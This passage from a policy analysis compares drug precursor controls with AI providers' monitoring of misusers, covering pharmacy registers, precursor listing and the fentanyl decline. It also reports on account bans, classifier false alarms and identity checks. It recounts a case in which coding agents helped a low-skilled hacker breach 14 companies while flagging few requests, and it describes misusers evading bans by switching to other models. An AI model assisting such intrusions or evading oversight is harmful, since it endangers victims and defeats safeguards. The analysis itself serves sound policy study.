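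Imports could easily take over because Mexican producers already held 40 to 60 per cent of the market and made a good product. They had smugglers and dealers in place and only needed to sell more. Samples seized in the United States in 2023 and profiled by DEA chemists had an average purity of 95.5 per cent (DEA, *Annual Methamphetamine Report*, 2025). Midgette and Reuter suspect that the controls spurred innovation after an initial disruption. A new open-weight model may at first have neither an established market share nor high quality.

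### Project STOP, a shared register of buyers

Queensland's Project STOP is the control on drug chemicals most similar to an AI company's monitoring of its users. It began in November 2005 as an electronic register of pseudoephedrine sales. A subsidiary of the Pharmacy Guild of Australia developed it with the Queensland police to stop "pseudo-runners", who went from pharmacy to pharmacy buying tablets for methamphetamine producers.

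*Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) describes how pharmacists check pseudoephedrine sales. The pharmacist enters the details of the customer's photo identification, and the system searches for recent transactions at every participating pharmacy. If it finds a match, the pharmacist can see the earlier purchases and refusals before deciding whether to sell. The records also give the police leads on runners and rogue pharmacists. Staff who hand over the medicine because they are worried about safety can record a "safety sale".

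Pharmacies in Western Australia logged 2.57 million requests for cold medicine between December 2007 and February 2014. Staff refused 0.9 per cent of them and recorded 2.2 per cent, more than twice as many, as "safety sales", meaning they sold the medicine out of caution instead of refusing. An AI company can close a customer's account without a face-to-face confrontation.

While the register was voluntary in Western Australia, refusals rose by about 14 per cent a year. After it became compulsory in November 2010, they levelled off for some months and then fell by an estimated 20 per cent a year. Hattingh and colleagues take this as a sign of success, which it would be if the runners had given up. But the runners may also have started to send buyers with clean records, whose purchases would look like anyone else's. A fall in the number of accounts banned by an AI provider would be ambiguous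 in the same way.

American experience makes the less flattering explanation credible. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) reports that police blamed smurfing for the state's many laboratories between 2008 and 2010, and that Tennessee and other states introduced electronic tracking in response. But Drug Topics, a trade magazine, reports that methamphetamine incidents rose in 2009 in three states that already had tracking, by 164 per cent in Oklahoma, 65 per cent in Kentucky and 34 per cent in Arkansas. Laboratories were increasing in number across the country at the time, so these figures do not prove that the registers failed, but they show that a register alone could not prevent the increase. A register can stop one person from buying too much, but a producer can still recruit other people to buy up to their own limits.

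The results in Queensland itself were mixed. Giommoni and colleagues report that laboratory detections fell slightly at first, rose sharply once 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined, and then levelled off. Arrests for supplying the drug increased for at least a year. Treatment admissions rose by about 33 in the month after the launch, began to fall after Australia tightened its rules on pseudoephedrine medicines in January 2006, and jumped again when recording sales became compulsory in 2008.

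Even the effect on production is disputed. Mazerolle and colleagues' *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* (2017) analysed 192 months of police data. Giommoni and colleagues say it found no significant change in production incidents, while a Czech review of the same literature describes a decrease.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the disappointing results: producers changed their methods, small laboratories multiplied, police changed their practices, and dealers imported methamphetamine, including high-quality crystal from Asia. The policing explanation deserves more attention. If the register gave detectives better leads, they would find more laboratories and arrest more suppliers, and the statistics would look worse because the monitoring worked. The studies cannot distinguish this effect from a real increase in production. The same problem affects any control that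 both prevents and detects wrongdoing.

### The Czech rules of 2009

Until 2008, Czech methamphetamine producers usually bought cold medicine in local pharmacies. After the government began to tighten its rules in 2009, they obtained it mainly from neighbouring countries and went on making the drug at home, whereas American dealers imported the finished drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) reports that organised groups and foreign nationals became more involved, and that industrial-style laboratories appeared in a market that "kitchen" producers had dominated. In 2017 the Czech Republic still accounted for 264 of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories that European Union countries reported.

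Petruželka and Barták examined monthly police and hospital records from 2004 to 2016. They used a statistical program to search each series for the months in which its average shifted, instead of choosing a start date for the law's effect themselves. This avoids the problem with the studies of Mexico's restrictions, where the choice of date was open to suspicion.

The program found no shift in total methamphetamine arrests in 2009, but average monthly arrests of foreigners rose from 3.3 to 7.8 in the middle of that year and to 14.9 in early 2013. Total arrests rose from 112 to 158 a month in 2013, and hospital admissions for non-fatal intoxication later rose from 2.2 to 4.4 a month. Petruželka and Barták attribute these later rises largely to a change in police priorities in 2013, not to the medicine rules.

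This is moderate evidence that the rules failed to shrink the market, but weaker evidence that they strengthened organised crime. Arrest data were missing for 2009, the crucial year, so the researchers estimated them. Arrests for organised methamphetamine crime fluctuated and were lower on average after 2014 than before 2006. The researchers also had no usable data on price or purity, so they could have missed a temporary shortage.

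### Temporary gains and permanent costs

Unlike drug producers, people with colds cannot avoid these rules. To estimate what the rules cost them, Finlay and colleagues asked 2,000 people online in 2014 to choose between cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. They calculated from these choices that a box would have to be $9.68 cheaper for people to accept having to ask for it at the counter, and $14.17 cheaper for them to accept needing a prescription. If every state imposed the counter rule, lawful buyers would lose the equivalent of about $550 million a year. A prescription rule in every state would raise the loss to about $810 million.

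Having to show identification did not significantly burden customers in the experiment. Most of the burden came from not being able to take the medicine off an open shelf, or from having to see a doctor. Customers could avoid both by choosing medicines containing phenylephrine, but there is little evidence that oral phenylephrine works better than a placebo.

The totals are rough because the choices were hypothetical. Participants also seemed to like limits on how much they could buy, which suggests that some misunderstood the question or were expressing support for the policy. Still, even a quarter of $550 million would be a substantial annual cost.

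Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, share Reuter and Caulkins's worry that the burden on lawful buyers outlasts the benefit. They judge that precursor controls were probably worthwhile at first, but that the accumulating burden may have offset much of the early gain. The argument is strongest for the pharmacy rules, which had little effect on the market even at the start. AI monitoring could follow the same course if it continues to burden lawful users after misusers have switched to open-weight models.

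This has to be weighed against the harm that small laboratories do to the people around them through fires, explosions, burns and contaminated homes. Scott Cunningham and colleagues cite national estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleaning up laboratories and $32 million for injuries and deaths. The total is a small fraction of the $23 billion that methamphetamine cost American society that year, and about a ninth of the estimated cost of keeping the medicine behind the counter. These estimates omit some harms, such as the lasting effects on children who grow up in these homes, but the missing harms would have to be very large for the total to match the cost of keeping the medicine behind the counter.

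The balance may be different where laboratories are common. Before its prescription rule, Mississippi had nearly four times as many seizures as the average state. It has about one per cent of the American population, so the extra inconvenience of a prescription, valued at $4.49 a box, would cost its residents roughly $2.6 million a year. The rule seems to have prevented 2,637 laboratories in two years, which works out at about $1,900 for each. Dividing the clean-up and injury costs of 2005 by the number of incidents in 2010 gives around $4,000 per laboratory. Both figures are crude, but on this comparison the rule could have been worthwhile in Mississippi even if it did nothing to the drug's price.

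That case weakens as the laboratories disappear, because the rule prevents less harm but burdens people with colds as much as before. By 2025 Mexico produced most of the methamphetamine available in the United States, but customers in Alabama still had to show identification to buy a decongestant.

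## Chemicals designed to escape the list: methamphetamine and fentanyl precursors

Since Mexico banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008, the producers who took over the American methamphetamine market have come to rely mainly on chemicals related to another precursor, P-2-P. Governments restricted P-2-P too, so producers looked for chemicals not yet on any list.

A 1988 UN treaty lists the chemicals whose trade governments must monitor. Traffickers can use the same list as customs officers to see which chemicals to avoid. A methamphetamine producer who can no longer buy P-2-P may be able to buy an unlisted chemical that converts into it, and then switch to another when governments list that one. Some of these replacements are ordinary industrial chemicals. Others are designer precursors, which Giommoni and colleagues define as chemicals created to bypass regulations, often with no legitimate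 use.

### Four listings in ten years

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how governments apply the UN drug treaties, gives the dates of one such chain in *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). The UN listed APAAN, a designer precursor of P-2-P, in 2014. It added APAA in 2019, MAPA in 2020, and BMK glycidic acid and eight closely related chemicals in 2024. None of these has a known legitimate use, so illegal drug producers were probably their only substantial buyers.

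The dates can't tell us how long each listing caused a shortage, because they show when the UN acted rather than when producers switched. But they do show that the list was usually behind the producers. In its report for 2024, INCB counted 147 chemicals in more than 500 incidents that governments had reported. Less than 15 per cent of the chemicals, at most 22, were under international control.

Producers can also go back to an old precursor. UNODC describes how they relied increasingly on P-2-P chemicals between 2014 and 2021, then returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in some countries after 2022, as more P-2-P chemicals came under control. By 2024, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine accounted for about two thirds of methamphetamine precursors seized. Their share of actual production may be smaller, because customs officers can more easily seize a listed chemical.

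A rule that named particular open-weight models would have the same weakness as a list of chemicals. Anyone could alter a banned model slightly and publish it under a new name.

### Why falling seizures need not mean a working control

Worldwide seizures of methamphetamine precursors fell by 85 per cent between 2014 and 2024, according to UNODC's 2026 figures. Seizures of the finished drug tripled over the same period, so the fall in precursor seizures does not show that the controls had left producers short of chemicals.

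The amount seized depends on two things:

Seizures = amount in circulation × share intercepted

In an invented example, producers buy 100 tonnes of a listed chemical and customs officers intercept 10 per cent of it. Producers then replace 90 tonnes with an unlisted chemical that officers have no power to hold. If officers still intercept 10 per cent of the remaining ten tonnes of the listed chemical, seizures fall from ten tonnes to one, although producers are buying as much as before.

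The 94 per cent fall in dismantled laboratories is misleading too, partly because production has moved to larger sites. AsiaNews' *Booming drug trafficking and scam centres in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that authorities in Myanmar dismantled 16 laboratories in Shan State in January 2026 and found 93 tonnes of chemicals and nearly 2.5 tonnes of crystal methamphetamine. American police used to find thousands of home laboratories each year, but those were far smaller.

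Seizures of the finished drug are also ambiguous because they rise when police work harder. The tripling is poor evidence of how much the market grew, though it would be unlikely during a serious shortage. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative for South-East Asia, said in June 2026 that "the market is not contracting" there, after a year of record seizures of both methamphetamine and ketamine.

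### Fentanyl: from the finished drug to its ingredients

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 100 times as potent as morphine, at first reached American users mostly from China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), China was the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that authorities seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017.

In 2019 China controlled fentanyl-type drugs as a class, because listing them one at a time would not have worked. INCB knew of 183 with no legitimate use by April 2026, and UNODC estimates that laboratories could make thousands. Class-wide scheduling covers every chemical that fits a legal description, including those nobody has made yet, so a small change to the molecule no longer makes it legal.

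The rule worked as designed. The US State Department reported in 2025 that the authorities had found almost no fentanyl entering directly from China since the rule took effect. But Chinese companies kept selling precursors, and criminal groups in Mexico used them to make fentanyl for the American market. Annual deaths from synthetic opioids continued to rise, reaching 77,695 in the year to June 2023.

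The UN began listing fentanyl precursors in 2017, with two chemicals. It added three in 2022 and two in 2024. China did not finish controlling all seven until June 2025.

Canada's records give some idea of how producers responded. Health Canada's *New and emerging drug threats in Canada* counts how often government laboratories identified each precursor in samples that contained no fentanyl. They found one chemical 39 times in 2021 but only ten times in 2022, the year Canada controlled it. They found a second chemical twice in 2023 and 18 times in 2024, and Canada controlled it in September 2024. This looks like substitution, but the numbers are small and depend on what police and health officials submitted. Producers did not always need a new chemical, since laboratories still found a precursor that Canada had controlled since 2016 about 50 times a year from 2021 to 2023.

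### Did a precursor shortage reduce American deaths?

American deaths from synthetic opioids fell to 37,393 in 2025, 52 per cent below their peak. If precursor controls caused much of this fall, it would be their greatest success by far. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl rigorous enough to include in their 2025 review, so the evidence comes from newer and more contested work.

In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* that a "supply shock", probably due to Chinese restrictions on precursors, was the main cause. Reuter and Caulkins had previously been sceptical of large claims for precursor controls. The team cited DEA tests showing that the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it also cited a fall in seizures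 and a spike in mentions of fentanyl shortages on Reddit in the middle of 2023.

The team also compared the United States with Canada. In Driscoll (2026), *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, Caulkins says that fentanyl deaths rose and fell in strong parallel in the two countries, despite their very different drug policies. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by members of the team, adds that Americans consume mainly fentanyl from Mexico, while Canada also produces its own. Producers in Mexico and Canada both depend on Chinese chemicals, so a disruption in China could explain the decline in both U.S. and Canadian deaths.

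The DEA's assessment supports this account. Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous* quotes the agency as saying that many Mexican producers struggled to obtain key precursors in 2024. Some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled chemicals abroad because they knew China was tightening its rules to match the UN list.

In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested whether purity and deaths moved together. The DEA's purity figure doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, then fell by more than half in the following year. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen in the first period. The table shows how the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths changed in each part of the country.

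| Region | While purity doubled | While purity fell by half |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose only in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues also showed how easily a misleading correlation can arise. Vangelov's team had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Deaths correlated more strongly with inflation (0.63) and consumer sentiment (−0.73). Neither has a pharmacological effect on overdoses, but both changed sharply during and after the pandemic, as deaths did.

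This is a serious criticism of the purity evidence, but it weakens the case for a shortage less. In 2023 the DEA concentrated on testing seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street. The apparent doubling of purity may therefore be partly an artefact, in which case we wouldn't expect deaths to have risen with it. The later fall may be exaggerated for the same reason. In British Columbia, where drug-checking services test what people buy, higher fentanyl concentrations were associated with more deaths, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly between districts.

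Other evidence of falling exposure does not depend on the DEA's samples. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found that fentanyl concentrations fell in the urine of people entering treatment in Chicago. But those people may have been using less fentanyl, and data from one city cannot establish a national trend.

Timing is a bigger problem for the supply-shock account. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that overdose death rates had peaked in 45 states before the middle of 2023. China stepped up its anti-drug efforts after a summit with the United States that November, and introduced its first export controls on fentanyl precursors bound for North America two years later. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked around the beginning of 2021, but purity stayed high until early 2024. A shortage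 is unlikely to have started the decline in most of these places.

It could still have made the decline much steeper. In the year to September 2024, deaths fell by between 44 and 49 per cent in all four American regions, although their earlier trends had differed. Such similar declines suggest a common cause, such as a precursor shortage or recovery from the pandemic. Dasgupta notes that homicides are on track to fall 46 per cent from their 2022 peak, which a shortage of fentanyl would hardly explain. The *Foreign Affairs* essay replies that overdose deaths began to fall well after the lockdowns ended and kept falling for two years.

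In *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025) at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention offer another explanation, which they call saturation. They argue that deaths rose as fentanyl replaced heroin, first in the east and then in the west. Once nearly all illegal opioids contained fentanyl, the danger to each user stopped growing, and a decline in the number of users could begin to reduce deaths. They estimate that 496,716 people died of opioid overdoses between 2016 and 2023, and that 606,499 would have died if the number of people at risk had stayed constant.

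Saturation explains well why eastern states improved first, but it doesn't explain the speed of the later fall in deaths as well. The estimated reduction from having fewer users is 18 per cent over eight years, whereas synthetic opioid deaths later halved in about two and a half years. Something else must have made each user less likely to die. Possible causes include wider distribution of naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, and a move from injecting fentanyl to smoking it. Dealers also mixed in more animal tranquillisers, which may have led people to use less fentanyl. Dowell and colleagues suggest that this mixing could be a sign that fentanyl or its precursors had become scarce.

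A precursor shortage probably contributed to the steep fall after late 2023, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. It is also uncertain which control, if any, caused the shortage.

Some producers may already have adapted by making a different drug. Canadian laboratories identified fentanyl 16,325 times in 2021 and 10,232 times in 2024, while identifications of its chemical relatives rose from 1,040 to 10,659. Someone who tracked only fentanyl would see a shrinking supply, even though the two counts together had grown. (A sample can contain both, so the combined figure includes some double counting.)

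### The regulators' answers

Regulators have tried to make the next substitution harder by listing whole families of chemicals. In 2024 the UN added 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs in a single decision, most of them close relatives that producers could have turned to. Canada went further in 2019 by extending its controls to the derivatives and analogues of a major fentanyl precursor. Listing a family blocks the easiest substitutions, but a producer can still move to another family. National law can also be slow to follow. The United States adopted its rule on the BMK glycidic acid family, *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical*, only in April 2026.

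Listing chemicals with no known lawful use costs legitimate companies almost nothing. Customs officers can treat every shipment as suspicious, and the listing doesn't restrict sales of cold medicine. But it works only against designer precursors. Producers who return to ephedrine, or to a common industrial chemical, can hide among lawful buyers again.

Cooperation with suppliers can cover chemicals that are not on any control list. INCB runs an online system through which exporting countries warn importing countries of shipments of listed chemicals. Since 2022 a voluntary version has covered unlisted ones. It tracked just over 700 shipments in 2024, compared with nearly 28,000 in the main system. INCB also publishes a list of chemicals for companies to watch, and in May 2026 Chinese authorities warned companies about eight chemicals that drug producers might try to obtain.

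The best-documented success came in March 2025, when governments used the main warning system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. United Nations in Ukraine reports that this amount could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl, and that the chemical had been on the UN list only since December 2024. The case suggests that listing a chemical can help quickly when officials are watching for it. Suppliers have less reason to cooperate when a chemical is unlisted. The State Department complained in 2025 that China had in many cases not acted against companies selling unlisted precursors.

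None of this establishes an effect on drug markets. A stopped shipment is an obstacle, but the buyer may have found another supplier the next week. The most recent rule in the review by Giommoni and colleagues dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. They warn that these chemicals may make future controls less effective than past ones.

### Speed of replacement

Among the drugs that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, the effects of controls lasted longest where producers had the fewest ways to adapt. Effects on methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years, while some effects on heroin and cocaine lasted much longer. The comparison is based on only a few heroin and cocaine rules, but the pattern is plausible.

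A simple model shows why speed matters on both sides. Let R be the time producers need to replace a controlled chemical, and L the time regulators then need to control the replacement. If the control works fully until producers have switched and not at all afterwards, then over repeated rounds

Share of time the control works = R / (R + L)

If producers need six months to replace a listed chemical and regulators need three years to list the replacement, the control works for six months in every 42, or 14 per cent of the time. Halving the regulators' delay raises the share to 25 per cent. So does doubling the time producers need, which is what listing whole families of chemicals is meant to do.

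For an AI provider, R is the capability lag, the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. L has no end, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Monitoring can therefore deny misusers a given level of ability only once, for the length of the lag. Releasing a stronger closed model starts another such period, but that helps only against misusers who need the extra ability.

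## What providers catch while misusers still use their models

Judging how much open-weight models weaken monitoring requires knowing what monitoring achieved while misusers still depended on closed models. The evidence is mostly providers' own reports about people they caught, plus a few cases that outsiders discovered. There are many cases because many misusers have stayed with closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online and found that the hackers mostly used closed models.

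### From a flagged message to a closed account

Monitoring starts with software because no company could pay people to read every conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the main tools. Classifiers are models that estimate whether a text belongs to a category such as threats of violence. Reasoning models are slower but can take more of the context into account. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. A provider can check both the user's request and the model's answer, and either block the exchange at once or let it continue and flag the account.

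A single message often reveals little, so OpenAI also looks for patterns within long conversations and across several. For example, a question about a politician's public appearances is ordinary, but it looks more worrying if the user spent the previous week describing a grudge against that politician.

Trained staff then read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the flag, act on it or pass the case on for closer investigation. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access. It says the company responds to reports from users and outsiders, and that people can appeal.

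Few cases reach the police. OpenAI notifies them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares what it learns from larger cases with the authorities and other companies "where appropriate". An AI company learns from its competitors only what they choose to share, which is much less than Australian pharmacists learned from Project STOP's shared register.

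The table shows Anthropic's published enforcement figures for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half (Anthropic, 2026). The last row counts material the company reported to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
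| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Items reported to NCMEC | 613 | 5,005 |

The number of bans doubled, but this doesn't show that misuse did. Anthropic may have had more users or better detection. The later page also gives broader grounds for a ban, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so many of the 1.45 million bans may have been for location alone.

The appeals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reversed only about one ban in 850, but that may understate how many bans were wrong. Fewer than 4 per cent of banned accounts led to an appeal, and some lawful users probably switched to another company instead.

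### A hacker whom the safeguards hardly slowed

In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS described a hacker who had broken into a friend's server and was using it to attack other targets. The friend copied the hacker's files before cleaning the machine. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The files also documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

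In all those sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine, fewer than one per company breached. None of the flags stopped him for long. He was not an expert, and OALABS found that Claude supplied much of the technical skill he lacked.

The flags also came late. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of them appeared after the hacker had already broken in, when he turned to making money from the stolen data. The logs do not show whether he succeeded.

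The models did not object earlier because the requests could have come from a security tester. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Testers and criminals look for the same weaknesses, often with the same tools, so their requests to a model can be identical. The tester has the owner's permission, but usually in a contract that the model has no access to. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren concludes from the case that nobody can tell lawful security work from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intent. OALABS doubts that even human reviewers could do it reliably. The models did object to selling stolen data, which no lawful test includes.

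The account's history could have helped expose the misuse. The hacker had taken over the Claude installation of a software developer who had used it for months to build websites. He broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied its contents two weeks later. A system that compares an account's present use with its past should detect a sudden switch from building websites to attacking companies. But the months of harmless work may also have made the account look trustworthy.

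The logs are not enough to determine this, because they record what the agents did on the hacker's machine but not what Anthropic and OpenAI noticed on their own computers. The ten flags therefore cover the models' immediate objections, which are only one part of monitoring. One of the companies may have flagged the account internally, but if so, it acted too late to prevent the 14 breaches.

The one per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of malicious sessions that safeguards catch. A hacker whom the models stopped on the first day would not have left 1,000 sessions for OALABS to find. The sample is also biased towards careless hackers. Uren notes that this one edited his CV on the hacked server, revealing his full name and education. And both models were a generation old by the time OALABS published.

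The case is still a useful baseline because the hacker had no equally capable open model to turn to. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months implies that none had matched it by February. Even without that alternative, monitoring did little to stop him. OALABS and Uren both suggest that he could have managed with an open model such as Kimi or Qwen, although neither tested this.

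### Two influence campaigns that gave themselves away

Monitoring worked much better against two propaganda campaigns. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned a group of accounts from Russia and another from Iran. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators had disguised their location.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports let OpenAI see the campaign from the inside. The operators controlled a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person, Mia Clark. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian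 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the institute's local staff apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they worked for Russians. OpenAI also found signs of a link to an organisation that reportedly took over the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

Operators' reports to their bosses are revealing but unreliable. In one, the operators claimed to have sent a forged message from an education authority in Lima telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they didn't cause, so investigators had to check each claim against outside evidence.

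The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify the contractor.

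Other propagandists have exposed themselves in much the same way. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. When propagandists use a provider's model for this kind of office work, the provider can learn things that their published propaganda would not show.

The bans probably achieved less than the investigation. The Iranian campaign ran for well over a year, with articles dating from July 2025 to October 2026. Much of the Russian institute's published material was original research by its staff, who could carry on without ChatGPT. OpenAI says both campaigns closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Iranians may have lost more than the Russians. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had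 helped them write English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

Exposure may have done more damage than the loss of the accounts, because editors can now check the invented journalists' names and the institute's staff can find out whom they work for. OpenAI did not name the outlets, which limits this benefit, though NPR identified two.

Both groups could have written articles and reports with an open-weight model on their own computers, where OpenAI would have seen nothing. Instead, they disguised their location and used ChatGPT, perhaps because it was more convenient or they didn't think about the risk.

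### What happens after a ban

Some banned users come back. OpenAI (2025) found that Stop News, an operation it had exposed the year before, was using its models again. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) calls another influence operation, STORM-2035, a "recidivist".

Others move to a competitor. In October 2025 OpenAI linked the people behind A2Z, an operation it had disrupted, to a campaign that Anthropic disrupted later. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble.ai sells tools for detecting deepfakes, told IT Brew that misusers switch models when they get banned. His business benefits from that view, but OpenAI's cases are consistent with it. In February 2026 OpenAI added that misusers may use several companies' models in one operation, so losing one account may not interrupt their work.

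These examples show that displacement happens, but not how common it is. A provider can detect a banned user's return only if it recognises them, and none of the companies' reports gives the share of banned users who return. Providers also can't distinguish a fraudster who gives up after a ban from one who downloads an open-weight model, because both stop sending requests. Nobody can therefore calculate the offset from the providers' records alone.

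### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million users and one in 10,000 is malicious. Its classifier detects 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

Malicious users: 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

Malicious users flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Innocent users flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

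Only about 900 of the 100,900 flagged users, or 0.9 per cent, are malicious. If staff spent ten minutes on each account, they would need nearly 17,000 hours. Catching all 1,000 malicious users would raise their share of the flagged accounts only to 1 per cent, because nearly all of those accounts belong to innocent users. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise the share to about 8 per cent.

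A second check can narrow the flagged accounts much further. Suppose the provider examines the history of every flagged account, and this check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. It clears 99 per cent of the innocent users, leaving about 1,000 of them alongside 810 malicious ones. Nearly half of the remaining accounts are malicious, but the provider has missed another 90 misusers.

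The weak point is the assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A security tester whose activity looks suspicious today will probably have a history from last month that looks equally suspicious. Suppose 10,000 of the wrongly flagged users do lawful work of this kind and fail both checks. The share of malicious accounts then drops to 7 per cent. If the provider could confirm the jobs of 9,000 of these users and exempt them, the share would rise again to 30 per cent.

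| Checks | Accounts still flagged | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100,900 | 900 | 0.9% |
| Classifier and history, unrelated mistakes | 1,810 | 810 | 45% |
| The same, but 10,000 lawful users fail both checks | 11,710 | 810 | 7% |
| The same, after exempting 9,000 of them | 2,710 | 810 | 30% |

These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be very different. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how often people misuse AI for crime remain limited. The calculation does explain why, in the OALABS case, the hacker went almost unchallenged while Claude flagged several policy violations by the researchers, who were building a tool to analyse his logs. A stricter classifier might have stopped him sooner, but it would also have blocked more people like the researchers.

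### Checking who the user is

In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases". The company said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), which compares two versions of its help page. Users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities.

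A verified name doesn't show what a user intends, but it makes a ban harder to evade, because the banned person needs someone else's documents to open a new account. Police can also use the name to begin an investigation.

A verified-access programme checks users' work as well as their identity. Once a security company shows that it tests networks for clients, the provider lets the company's staff make requests it would refuse from others. This supplies the context that was missing in the OALABS case. It also lets the provider be stricter with everyone else without blocking as much lawful work. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an extreme version, since only selected organisations got the model at all.

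Neither measure protects against stolen access. The OALABS hacker used a real developer's installation, and an identity check when the developer signed up would not have revealed the theft. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a customer's API key, which lets software use a model at the customer's expense, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Verification may even make an account more attractive to thieves. A criminal could also pay a verified tester for access.

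Monitoring and identity checks reduce lawful users' privacy. OpenAI restricts which staff can read flagged conversations and requires them to keep the content confidential, but those staff still read them. In the example above, reviewing every flagged account would mean reading the conversations of 100,000 innocent people to find 900 misusers. Identity checks add a legal name to a record that may include questions about illness, debt or a failing marriage. Showing identification did not significantly bother the cold-medicine buyers in Finlay and colleagues' experiment, but they revealed only that they had a cold, which is much less than an AI provider's records may reveal.

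Users also lose work when a model refuses a legitimate request or gives a worse answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic promised in June to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns. Before that, someone could receive a weaker answer and rely on it without knowing it was weaker. The change is fairer to lawful users, but misusers also learn which of their requests the company has caught.

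Verified access shifts part of the burden to people who cannot easily prove what they do. An employee of a large security firm can supply a contract and a company address, while a student or an independent researcher may have neither. Nobody has estimated these costs in money, as Finlay and colleagues did for cold medicine.

### What there was to lose

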